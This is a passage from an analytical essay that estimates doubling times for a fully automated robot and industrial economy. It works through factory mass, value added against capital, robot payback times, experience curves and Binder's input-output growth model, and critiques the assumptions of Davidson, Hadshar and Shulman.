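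The 100 days also start only once the design works. An engineered animal may develop faults after weeks or months, so each round of testing could take longer than many generations of flies. Supporters of the proposal expect AI systems to do the equivalent of one or two centuries of human research, then avoid most of this testing by simulating whole organisms accurately. The proposal depends far more on these simulations than on how fast flies multiply, and the biology of flies gives no evidence about whether the simulations are possible.

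Feeding the organisms would also be difficult. The last doubling alone would add half a billion tonnes of them in two days. The world's farms produce about a billion tonnes of rice straw a year, so growers would have to stockpile huge amounts of feed.

### Heat and energy

The physicist Jeremy England, in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), derived a minimum for the heat that a replicator must give off. At the scale of molecules, any process can in principle run backwards, although for a bacterium this would mean the new cell turning back into the food it came from. The more strongly a process favours its forward direction, the more entropy it must produce. For a simple replicator, the bound is

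entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(b/δ)

where b is the rate at which the replicator copies itself and δ is the rate at which a copy falls apart into its original ingredients. The entropy is in units of Boltzmann's constant and includes both the heat given off, divided by temperature, and the change inside the replicator. A durable replicator has a small δ, so it must produce more entropy than a fragile one that copies itself equally fast.

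Speed has little effect on the minimum because it appears inside a logarithm. Copying daily instead of yearly multiplies b by 365 but adds only 5.9 units to the minimum. A whole bacterium has a much higher minimum because reversing its growth would require undoing an enormous number of chemical reactions. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (2025) repeats an estimate that some bacteria come within a factor of ten of the minimum entropy for replication.

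Applying the bound to real cells is controversial. *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016) argues that biologists cannot estimate the chance that replication reverses from the rate at which cells die, because a dead cell has not turned back into food. It adds that a living cell gives off heat through metabolism even when it isn't replicating. Heat alone can also be misleading. *Charting dissipation across the microbial world* (2025) describes a possible form of growth in which cells absorb heat but still satisfy the second law of thermodynamics through the chemicals they release.

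For robots, the bound rules out very little. It sets a minimum amount of entropy per copy, not a minimum copying time, and industrial machinery wastes far more energy than the bound requires for other reasons. The total energy available is a more practical limit. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots at 100 watts each, similar to a human body. Starting from 100,000 robots, that is only about 30 doublings, which would take a month if the population doubled daily, or about three and a half years if it doubled every six weeks, like rats.

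## Estimates from factory output and robot costs

Living things show how fast replicators can multiply. To estimate how fast today's kinds of presses, furnaces and robots could do so, forecasters have used the output of existing factories and the price of existing robots. Each estimate takes a line or two of arithmetic. The resulting doubling times range from a few weeks to about two years, largely because each estimate leaves out a different part of the cost of copying an economy.

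### A car factory's weight in cars

*AI 2027* claims that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. Hyundai's Metaplant near Savannah, Georgia, offers a rough test. It has the capacity to make 300,000 vehicles a year (Fortune, 2025), which would weigh about 600,000 tonnes if an electric car weighs about 2 tonnes.

The plant's weight is harder to estimate. Global Atlanta reported that builders had used 27,000 tons of steel when the frame was just over 80% complete, which suggests about 30,000 tonnes for the whole frame. Judging by two other car buildings, the concrete probably weighs several times as much. Just Auto lists 6,400 tons of steel and 66,300 cubic metres of concrete for Factory 56, a Mercedes assembly hall. Porsche gives 22,000 tons of steel and 46,000 cubic yards of concrete for a body shop.

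| Concrete per tonne of steel | Estimated weight of Hyundai's buildings | Time to make that weight in cars |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tonnes, as in the Porsche body shop | 160,000 tonnes | 3 months |
| 25 tonnes, as in the Mercedes hall | 780,000 tonnes | 16 months |

Allowing 50,000 tonnes for presses, robots and conveyors would add another month. The claim is therefore plausible, although a plant with very heavy foundations could take somewhat longer than a year.

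But most of a car's weight arrives at the plant already made. Volkswagen's factory in Chattanooga used to get all the stamped metal parts for its Passat from press shops in several states, according to the State of Tennessee's *Gestamp Chattanooga To Expand, Build New Facility In Hamilton County*. Hyundai plans to supply the Metaplant from a separate steel mill with a capacity of 2.7 million tons a year, according to AlbanyCEO's *Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America Celebrates Grand Opening in Georgia* (2025). Even on the Savannah site, a battery factory accounts for most of the investment. The comparison leaves out the weight of the steel mill and the parts suppliers' factories.

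The comparison also counts cars, which cannot stamp door panels or pour the foundation of a new plant. It treats all tonnes alike, although a tonne of concrete is far easier to make than a tonne of robots or press tools. It therefore shows only how quickly a plant handles material.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calculates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023) that the car industry, if converted, could make a billion human-sized robots a year while producing the same total weight of machinery. He puts the industry's revenue at just over $2 trillion, or about $2,000 per robot. At $50,000 each, the price he gives for one of the better industrial robots, the same revenue would pay for only 40 million. Shulman accepts that high-end robots are worth more per kilogram than cars, and expects AI to remove most of the wage bill. His estimate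 of a billion still depends on robots becoming about as cheap per kilogram as cars.

### Value added and capital

Prices make it possible to compare products as different as cars and concrete, but sales figures overstate how much a factory itself produces. Audi spent more than a billion euros on a plant in Mexico that can build 150,000 cars a year. At an assumed €40,000 each, a year's cars would sell for €6 billion, enough to pay for about six such plants. But much of that money goes to the plant's 180 or so suppliers. Value added corrects for this by subtracting the cost of the materials, parts and energy that a factory buys from its sales.

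Davidson and Hadshar compare value added with physical capital for the whole of US manufacturing. In 2022 it produced about $2.6 trillion of value added using $5.4 trillion of capital. (Their paper prints billions for both, which does not affect the ratio.) Dividing capital by yearly value added gives

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

which they take as a first estimate of the doubling time. Their summary table has the fraction upside down. It defines the doubling time as value added divided by capital, but that is 0.48 per year, a growth rate. The summary formula for robot payback, a wage divided by the cost of a robot, contains the same slip. The worked examples in the text are the right way up.

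At constant output, manufacturing would need about two years to produce the value of its own capital. If each new machine went to work at once, the growth rate would be 0.48 per year and the doubling time would be 0.693 / 0.48 years, or about 17 months. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, the growth rate would drop to 0.38 and the doubling time would rise to 22 months.

Davidson and Hadshar then shorten their two-year estimate to "roughly 1 year or less". They consider two reasons the estimate might be too fast. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they think this matters little because determined builders have finished ambitious ones sooner. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the labour that makes the capital, very roughly half the total. They expect robots to be cheaper than workers, and the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh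 the remaining labour cost.

The 2022 statistics support a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar reduce this to one year by assuming that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive. They base the assumption on existing differences in productivity. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about six, which they lower because new factories are hard to build quickly. They also acknowledge that some of the gap between firms comes from better equipment, which AI could not improve quickly without advanced robots.

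The ratio also covers only manufacturing, but making a machine requires ore, electricity and transport too. Suppose manufacturers contribute half of a machine's value, and the other half comes from mines, power companies and railways that need twice as much capital per dollar of value added. Making $100 of machinery a year then takes about $312 of capital instead of $208. The growth rate falls from 0.48 to 0.32 per year, and the doubling time rises from 17 months to 26. Finding the real proportions would require national input-output tables.

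Much of the $2.6 trillion is also food, medicine and other goods that cannot serve as industrial equipment. The calculation treats the factories that make these goods, such as dairies, as if they could make industrial equipment of equal value.

### How quickly a robot earns its price

The second estimate from Davidson and Hadshar uses payback time. They imagine humanoid robots that can do any manual job, run by AI systems as skilled as the best workers. A US labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive, so its work would be worth $240,000. Humanoids cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000 to make, and Davidson and Hadshar take $100,000 as typical. The robot earns its price in

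100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

They call this payback time the doubling time, but the number of robots would double sooner if their earnings were reinvested continuously. The growth rate would then be one divided by the payback time, or 2.4 per year, and the doubling time would be 0.693 times the payback time, or about three and a half months. A single robot could not achieve this, because it would have to earn the full price of a second robot before the second could start work, but a fleet of 1,000 would earn enough to buy a new one about every three and a half hours.

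| Estimate | Value of a year's work | Price of a robot | Payback time | Doubling time with instant reinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | $240,000 | $100,000 | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| Shulman, taking "a few hundred thousand" as $300,000 | $300,000 | $50,000 | 2 months | 6 weeks |
| Binder | $263,000 | $30,000 | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |

The three agree closely on the value of the robot's work and differ mainly on the robot's price. Binder has the shortest payback time, but none of the three treats the last column as a forecast for the economy.

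### Paying for new factories

Davidson and Hadshar make two corrections to their five-month estimate. The first is needed because a robot's price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. An owner who expects a factory to last ten years recovers about a tenth of its cost from each year's products. But existing factories are already busy, so doubling production in a year requires a new factory, and the price of that year's robots has to cover its full cost. The factory part of the price then rises tenfold. More generally, it is multiplied by the factory's lifetime divided by the doubling time.

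How much this matters depends on how much of the robot's price pays for factories and equipment, including those of the suppliers. Call that share s, and let T be the time in years that robots need to earn the corrected cost. In thousands of dollars,

240T = 100(1 − s) + 100s × (10/T)

The left side is what a robot earns in T years. The right side contains the ordinary costs of building a robot and the enlarged cost of the factories.

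| Share of the price that pays for factories | Time to earn the full cost | Doubling time with instant reinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| 10% | 10 months | 7 months |
| 20% | 13 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 19 months | 13 months |
| All | 24 months | 17 months |

Even if factory costs make up just 10% of a robot's price, they double the payback time. Davidson and Hadshar do not choose a share, but they observe that a two-year doubling would be affordable, since factory costs would be only five times higher and the robots would have much longer to earn them back. Judging by the table, two years seems close to the most this correction could require with ten-year factories, because that figure corresponds to a robot whose entire price is factory cost.

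Davidson and Hadshar also adjust for the added cost of building factories quickly. A new factory takes one to two years to build. They reason that doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks, a 50-fold acceleration with very large cost penalties. That acceleration, to a week or two per factory, seems greater than necessary, since a factory finished in two months would still have three months left to make robots.

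Recent car plants took more than a year to build. Hyundai's Georgia plant made its first car less than two years after breaking ground, according to AAP's *Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America Celebrates Grand Opening, Powering U.S. Economic Growth*. Factory 56 took two and a half years, and Audi's plant in Mexico took 1,245 days, or 3.4 years, from the first stone to the start of production.

When the construction lag is long, the doubling time can be shorter than the lag. If money earned today turns into working robots only after L years, the growth rate g satisfies g exp(gL) = 2.4. The equation for fruit flies has the same form, with the time from egg to adult in place of the lag.

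| Construction lag | Doubling time at a payback of 5 months |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 months |
| 1 year | 9 months |
| 2 years | 13 months |
| 3.4 years | 17 months |

If robots earn 2.4 times their price every year, their earnings can pay for many replacements while the first replacements are still being built. These figures leave out the extra cost of new factories, so a full calculation would give longer doubling times.

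### About one year, or a few years

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the two corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it, assuming that human thinking and planning make up half the cost of a robot and that AI would do this work almost for free. This brings the estimate back to "about 1 year or less". They trust it less than the one based on value added.

The paper does not state that conclusion consistently. It explains that real robots might double towards the shorter end of the range, because people would help and existing factories could switch to robot production, but then states that initial doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years". Elsewhere it gives a figure on the order of a year, and its later calculation of how far doubling times could fall starts from one year. The difference is large, since doubling every year for ten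 years multiplies the number of robots by about 1,000, while doubling every three years multiplies it by about 10.

Shulman made a similar calculation two years earlier in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. He distinguishes the financial return on a robot, which gives a payback of "some months", from the physical return, which is how quickly machines can produce an equal quantity of machines. He says that doubling everything in a year requires building a factory for that year's production alone, which raises capital costs about tenfold. He expects mass production, better designs and no longer paying people for skilled thinking to cut costs by at least as much. These changes roughly cancel, so he estimates a doubling time of less than a year, later falling to months.

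For a $50,000 robot that does $300,000 of work a year, the factory equation gives a doubling time of about 11 months if the whole price counts as factory cost. Cutting the price to $5,000 reduces it to about three and a half months. Shulman's conclusion therefore follows from his inputs, but the step from "under a year" to "months" depends on the tenfold price cut, for which he offers no data.

Shulman and Davidson agree, but their estimates should not count as independent evidence. They use the same method, and Shulman says in the interview that he advised Davidson on an earlier report about the speed of AI progress.

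### Why payback time misleads

A payback time compares two prices, and a rapid increase in robots would change both. Today's wages are high partly because workers are scarce. Once robots outnumbered the machines, vehicles and building sites that needed operators, another robot would add much less than $240,000 of work a year.

Suppose robot labour became so plentiful that wages fell by 90%. The robot in the example would then earn $24,000 a year. If labour made up 60% of its $100,000 price, the price would fall only to $46,000, because the metal, power and equipment would cost as much as before. The payback time would rise from 5 months to 23, even though the robot, the factory and the time needed to build each of them had not changed.

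Turning the value of a robot's work into more robots also depends on how much machinery is for sale. A robot that earns $240,000 by cleaning hotels makes no motors, so its owner has to buy them from manufacturers. It is reasonable to assume that manufacturers will have enough to sell for the first million robots, but not once robot builders want more motors than the industry can make. Builders would then bid up the price, and growth would depend on how quickly motor factories could expand.

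Payback time still helps predict whether investors would want robots. A machine expected to earn back its price in five months would attract a great deal of investment even if that estimate were wrong by a factor of five. The ratio of value added to capital is better evidence of how quickly suppliers could respond, because it at least counts the factories as capital.

### Falling costs and faster doubling

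The estimates so far assume a constant doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to shrink, because manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. On an experience curve, unit cost falls by roughly the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same resources produce twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

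They found no trustworthy curve for robots, so they collected figures from other industries:

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| The economy as a whole | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, from an investment firm that gives no raw data | 1 |

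Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five doublings and treat chips as a famous outlier. Some of the figures, those for agriculture, chips and the whole economy, count doublings of cumulative research spending rather than of units produced. Applying these to robots assumes that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does.

If n doublings halve the cost, each doubling takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before. With n = 3 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next three take 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. The times shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into less than five years. The limit is two years if n = 1 and just under eight if n = 5. No physical process can do this, so the curve must stop holding at some point, and forecasters need some way of deciding where.

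### Nine orders of magnitude

Davidson and Hadshar start the curve at 10⁵ robots, because fewer than 100,000 humanoids had been made at the time of writing. Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 for 2025 would hardly change this. The curve ends at 10¹⁴ robots, the number that 5% of the Earth's sunlight could power. If costs halve with every n doublings in the number of robots, this billionfold increase shortens the doubling time by a factor of 10^(9/n).

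The starting point also matters. Although humanoids are new, makers of their motors, metals and electronics already have much of the experience that lowers costs. The last column below therefore starts from 10⁹ robots instead, Shulman's estimate of how many would weigh as much as the cars made in one year.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Final doubling time, starting from 10⁵ robots | Final doubling time, starting from 10⁹ |
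|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 5 weeks |
| 3 | 9 hours | 8 days |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 5 minutes |

Davidson and Hadshar round the figures in the middle column to a few days, a few hours and less than a second. They take the results as support for eventual doubling times of days or weeks, similar to their figures for fruit flies and rats.

The last of the three results, a doubling time of 0.03 seconds, is physically impossible. Light travels about 9,500 kilometres in that time, less than the diameter of the Earth, so a signal could not cross the planet before the number of robots doubled. The final doubling would add 50 trillion robots, and the sunlight allotted to them would supply about six joules for each new robot during the doubling, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight 60 centimetres.

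This also casts doubt on the slower results, because they come from the same formula. Each new robot in the final doubling would have less than 2 kilowatt-hours for its construction if doubling took nine hours, and about 28 if it took six days. NASA's lunar factory needed about 150 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so 28 would make less than 200 grams. Future methods could use far less energy, but building a 60-kilogram robot with 28 kilowatt-hours would require a more than 300-fold improvement and leave no energy to run the existing robots. The energy limit would slow growth well before the robots reached it.

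Growth could still become very fast with fewer robots. With n = 5, the formula gives a doubling time of about two weeks when there are 10¹² robots, a hundredth of the limit. If the same 5% of sunlight were already available, each new robot would have about 7,000 kilowatt-hours, close to what 50 kilograms of machinery would need based on NASA's figure. The energy supply could therefore support a two-week doubling time, but only if the solar farms had already been built. The formula does not include the solar farms' own doubling time.

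The calculation covers robots but not the factories, machines and infrastructure they depend on, which Davidson and Hadshar name as one big uncertainty. Any of these could hold back growth if its costs fell more slowly and nothing could replace it. Suppose robots and power stations each make up half the cost of expansion. The cost of robots halves with every doubling, while the cost of power stations halves only once every ten doublings, the slow end of the range for energy. After 30 doublings, robots cost almost nothing and power stations cost an eighth of what they did. Expansion is then 16 times cheaper, so a doubling that once took a year takes about three weeks, compared with 0.03 seconds if robots were the only cost.

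## Estimates from national input-output tables

The ratio of value added to capital in manufacturing leaves out the mines, power companies and railways that manufacturers depend on. National input-output tables include them and list what each industry buys from every other, so an economist can trace a machine tool back to its steel, and the steel back to the ore and electricity used to make it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder uses the US tables to calculate how fast the whole network could copy itself if machines did all the work and all surplus output went into expansion. The main results are doubling times of 9 and 14 months, depending on how many hours the plants run. These figures come from Binder's May 2026 revision, which has somewhat lower growth rates than the original because it uses more realistic assumptions about robots and computing.

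### The data

The calculation applies von Neumann's growth theory to 398 industries, up from two in the earlier example of steel and machines. Binder needs to know what each industry uses up per dollar of output, what capital it must have on hand, and how quickly that capital wears out.

The first of these comes from tables that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compiled for 2017, the latest year available in this much detail. Each entry is an industry's spending on one input divided by the industry's sales. For example, if aluminium smelters sold $10 billion of metal and bought $3 billion of electricity, the entry would be 0.3.

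For capital, Binder uses the bureau's estimates of the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. Separate tables divide these into about 60 types, such as metalworking machines, trucks and warehouses, and Binder matches each type with the industry that makes it. For example, a chemical plant's capital is divided into dollar amounts of construction, pumps and electrical equipment. Because private companies also depend on roads, water systems and publicly owned power plants, Binder adds about $7 trillion of these to the $27 trillion of private capital.

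The bureau publishes capital figures for only about 70 groups of industries, so every industry in the model gets its group's average ratio of capital to output. A chip plant in the model therefore needs no more capital per dollar of sales than an average electronics factory.

Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year, and buildings lose 2–4%. Part of this loss is obsolescence, which would disappear if technology stood still, so the model probably overstates wear. But machines that run day and night may wear out sooner. Binder finds that if wear increased in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by about 0.025 a year for plants running wartime hours and by 0.09 for plants running nonstop.

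### Free labour and priced labour

If labour cost nothing and plants kept their current operating hours, the maximum growth rate would be 0.61 a year. Including the cost of the robots and computers that replace workers lowers it to 0.56 a year, at which the economy would double in about 15 months.

The tables have no humanoid robot industry, so Binder constructs one. Its purchases are a weighted average of those made by the machinery (40%), electronics (30%), motor vehicle (20%) and electrical equipment (10%) industries, and its plants need as much capital as car factories. Each $30,000 robot does the jobs of about four people who cost $70,000 a year each, so an industry needs about 10 cents' worth of robots for every dollar it now pays each year for physical work.

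The AI systems that control the robots, and those that replace office workers, run in data centres. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling, and replaces about 130 workers. That adds 5 cents of capital per dollar of yearly wages.

These amounts are small compared with the capital industry already uses. By Davidson and Hadshar's figures, US manufacturing has about $208 of buildings and equipment for every $100 of yearly value added. If $50 of that value added went to wages for physical work, replacing the workers would take $5 of robots and $2.50 of computing capital, which would increase the capital stock by less than 4%. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robots make up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%.

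In a later essay, Binder concludes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but the longer calculation gives a larger effect. If robots cost $300,000 each and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the growth rate at present hours would fall from 0.56 to 0.33, and the doubling time would rise from 15 months to 25. In the manufacturing example, the extra capital would rise from $7.50 to $75, more than a third of what the factories already have. Growth would still be far faster than today's. The robot price is uncertain. Binder puts the cost of current full-sized humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and expects mass production to reduce it, as it did for cars.

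The computing requirement is even less certain. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain, but whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If AI systems needed a hundred times as much computing as Carlsmith's central figure, each server would replace 1.3 workers instead of 130, and its rent, about $140,000 a year at present prices, would exceed their wages. In comments on LessWrong, Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase in the requirement could slow growth substantially, but expects the slowdown to be temporary because the cost of running AI systems keeps falling. Binder also assumes that the research needed to create the AI and robotic workers is already complete.

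### Longer hours, poorer ore and delays

Binder estimates the gain from longer hours using a Census Bureau survey in which plants report how much they could produce on their present shifts and in an emergency, working around the clock with stops for maintenance. A fourth case assumes that every plant runs all 168 hours of the week, which is a theoretical limit. The increase varies between industries because some already run longer hours than others. Construction crews work about 40 hours a week, while power companies run the equivalent of 140.

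The table gives the growth rate per year as Binder adds each cost in turn.

| Costs included so far | Present hours | Full output on present shifts | Emergency hours | All 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
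| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before subtracting consumption, the economy doubles in 14 months if plants run emergency hours and in 9 months if they never stop. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two, because robots could do maintenance faster than people, but furnaces would still have to cool and cutting tools would wear out.

Binder doubles the capital that mines and oil and gas fields need. This increase may be too small, because separate calculations at emergency hours, even before lags, give 0.50 for an economy run entirely on nuclear power and 0.45 for one run entirely on solar power with batteries.

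An economy growing at these rates would make very different things from today's:

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at the maximum growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

The calculated growth rate applies only once industry has these proportions. Binder separately models the changeover from the current economy, which takes several years.

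### How a construction lag slows growth

A simplified economy with one kind of capital shows why delays matter more when growth is fast. Each unit of capital produces r units of new capital a year, and the new capital starts work L years after the economy commits resources to it. The capital that starts work at time t therefore depends on how much capital there was at t − L:

dK/dt = r K(t − L)

If K grows as exp(gt), this becomes a rearranged form of the equation for reinvested robot earnings:

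g = r exp(−gL)

The factor exp(−gL) is the ratio of the economy's size when it committed the resources to its size when the new capital arrives. With r = 2 and no lag, the growth rate is 2 a year and the doubling time is 4.2 months. With a lag of half a year, the equation gives g ≈ 1.13, since 2 × exp(−1.13 × 0.5) is about 1.13, and the doubling time is 7.3 months.

| Capital produced per unit of capital each year (r) | Doubling time with no lag | Doubling time with a half-year lag |
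|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.6 months | 20.4 months |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 11.8 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 7.3 months |
| 4 | 2.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 8 | 1.0 months | 3.5 months |

The lag adds less than a quarter to the doubling time at the top of the table but more than triples it at the bottom. There, making machinery more productive does little to shorten the doubling time unless builders also work faster.

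The same formula roughly reproduces Binder's full model. Binder assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Equipment and buildings each make up about half of new capital, so the average lag is about three and a half months. With r set to 0.70, the emergency rate before lags, the formula gives 0.59, the same as the full calculation.

An average lag of six months corresponds to a building that takes about a year to complete, because builders use materials gradually. The first beams are installed a year before the building opens and the last fittings shortly before. Tesla completed its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish large projects in three to six months. But even if buildings had an average lag of two years, equivalent to four-year projects, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.49 per year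 at emergency hours and double in 17 months, assuming equipment arrived at once and mining costs stayed the same. Ordinary construction delays therefore cannot slow this economy to anywhere near today's growth rate.

### Setting some output aside for people

The first four rows of Binder's table assume that people consume nothing. To estimate how much they would choose to consume, Binder uses a standard formula from economics, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

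growth rate = (g − ρ) / θ

Here g is the maximum growth rate. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value consumption a year from now than consumption today, partly because a disaster might prevent them from enjoying it. The number θ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If θ is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and if θ is 2, a quarter as much.

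Setting ρ to 0.10 and θ to 1.5 reproduces Binder's results to within rounding. The growth rate at emergency hours falls from 0.59 to about 0.32, a doubling in 26 months. For plants that run continuously, it falls from 0.95 to 0.57, a doubling in 15 months. Published estimates of θ range from about 1 to 2, which would give doubling times of 17 to 34 months at emergency hours. Consumption affects the result more than depletion and construction lags together, and it depends on people's choices, which cannot be predicted from production statistics.

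Binder suspects that competition would push investment above what the formula implies. A government that feared its neighbour might not feel free to choose slower growth. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years.

### The same calculation for other countries

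Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 tables with only 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data have known problems, the growth rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, which means doubling in about 15 months. The United States also has a rate of 0.54 with these tables, compared with 0.61 with the detailed ones, so the coarser data seem to lower the result slightly. Binder found no reliable data for China but expects a somewhat faster rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour.

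The narrow range suggests that the US result isn't just a product of US accounting methods. However, Greece (0.51) and New Zealand (0.64) both rank above Germany, which most people would consider better able to build its own machine tools. The calculation measures how much capital each country's industries use per unit of output, not whether the country can make the machinery they need.

### Production without people

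All these results assume that robots simply take over the jobs in existing factories. Binder notes in the essay that industry designed those factories around human workers and their wages. The third part of Binder's series therefore recalculates the growth rate using other production methods that companies use now or have used in the past. Its central range is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

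Binder is most confident about the change of no longer making things that exist only for human workers. Fully automated companies would not need office blocks, payroll departments, staff meals or driver's cabs. Removing these raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. The starting rate is 0.68 rather than 0.59 because it assumes the fastest construction times yet demonstrated, with no permit delays, and leaves out the depletion of ores and fuels.

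On Binder's assumptions, better management and other improvements from AI would add little more than a tenth to productivity, far less than the two- to fourfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar assume. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes about a third of the differences between plants to things AI could improve, and half of the resulting gain to savings in labour, which would already be cheap.

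A third change is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Consider one factory building that costs $100 and loses 2% of its value a year, and another that does the same job, costs $80 and loses 5%. The yearly cost of each is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate of wear:

| Interest rate | Yearly cost of the durable building | Yearly cost of the cheap building |
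|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7 | $8 |
| 70% | $72 | $60 |

The durable building is the better choice at today's interest rates, but the cheap one would be better if the money saved could grow at 70% a year elsewhere in the economy. Binder points out that an economy doubling yearly would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would hardly matter for nearly all of its working life. How far engineers could cut costs by making capital less durable is guesswork. For the more ambitious version, Binder asked the AI model Claude to estimate how much cheaper each type of capital could become, and its answers are not based on measurements.

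The fourth change is to use more labour and less machinery. Companies would do this because, in Binder's model, robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. The size of the effect depends on how easily each industry can make the switch. Economists have measured this only for small changes in wages, so applying their measurements to a 92% fall is a long extrapolation.

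### Why older methods copy themselves faster

Industry has already used methods that need more labour and less machinery. Binder calculated the free-labour growth rate from US input-output tables and found that it has more than halved since 1947. Over that period manufacturers got better at saving expensive labour, largely by adding machinery. This raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed per tonne of product, and an automated economy's growth rate depends on how much capital it needs.

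Two hypothetical steel mills with the same output illustrate the trade-off. The old mill has $100 million of equipment and 500 workers, and the modern one has $200 million of equipment and 50 workers. Wages are $70,000 a year, and interest and wear together cost 15% of the equipment's value each year.

| | Old mill | Modern mill |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of wages and equipment today | $50 million | $33.5 million |
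| Robots and computing needed to replace the workers | $5.3 million | $0.5 million |
| Total capital after automation | $105.3 million | $200.5 million |

Today the modern mill is cheaper to run than the old one. After automation, an economy could build nearly two old mills with the resources needed for one modern mill, and so produce nearly twice as much steel.

An economy could not use only 1947 methods, because industry that year made no robots or modern chips. Binder lets each product be made with the methods of whichever of five years (1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017) was cheapest, but only in the 97 of 398 industries whose products are similar enough across years to compare. Each choice includes all of that year's inputs, so a 1972 aluminium smelter comes with 1972 building methods. The cheapest methods tend to be the oldest ones for heavy materials and those of 1987 for most machinery.

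| Production methods, at emergency hours with the fastest construction times | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without capital and services for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, with better management, shorter-lived capital and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–7 months |
| 2017 methods without capital and services for human workers, plus the most comparable older methods | 1.12 | 7 months |
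| All comparable older methods, with better management and shorter-lived capital | 1.69–1.84 | about 5 months |

The estimate of 1.12 is the best supported of the faster ones, because it compares products measured in physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. The fastest estimates also compare machinery by its inflation-adjusted price, although a machine tool from 1987 may not be able to make what a 2017 factory needs. All five estimates leave out consumption. Including it, with the same values of ρ and θ as before, would lower a range of 1 to 2 a year to between 0.6 and 1.27, and lengthen the doubling time from 4–8 months to 7–14 months.

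### Simpler models of full automation

Economists had reached similar conclusions with much simpler models, which treat the economy as one good that serves for both consumption and investment. Binder cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson as an early example. In ordinary growth models, extra capital becomes less and less useful because there are not enough workers to operate it. If capital earns a third of national income, a common assumption, doubling the capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 26%. Once machines can do all the work, doubling the capital also doubles the workforce, and output doubles too. The growth rate is then

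g = sA − δ

where s is the share of output saved and invested, A is the output produced each year per unit of capital, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out.

US output was about $19.5 trillion in 2017. Dividing it by Binder's $34 trillion of capital gives A ≈ 0.57. If 7% of the capital wears out each year:

| Share of output invested | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
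| 20% | 0.04 | 15 years |
| 50% | 0.22 | 38 months |
| 100% | 0.50 | 17 months |

The last row is fairly close to Binder's 0.61 for free labour at present hours. The agreement is partly luck, since the simple formula treats services such as haircuts and hospital care as if they could be turned into machines. The input-output calculation removes this error by counting only industries that contribute to expansion. In the simple formula, halving the share invested reduces growth by more than half, because some investment must first replace worn-out capital.

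Trammell and Korinek surveyed what growth theory implies about AI and concluded that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. This supports Binder's decision to leave new technology out of the calculation.

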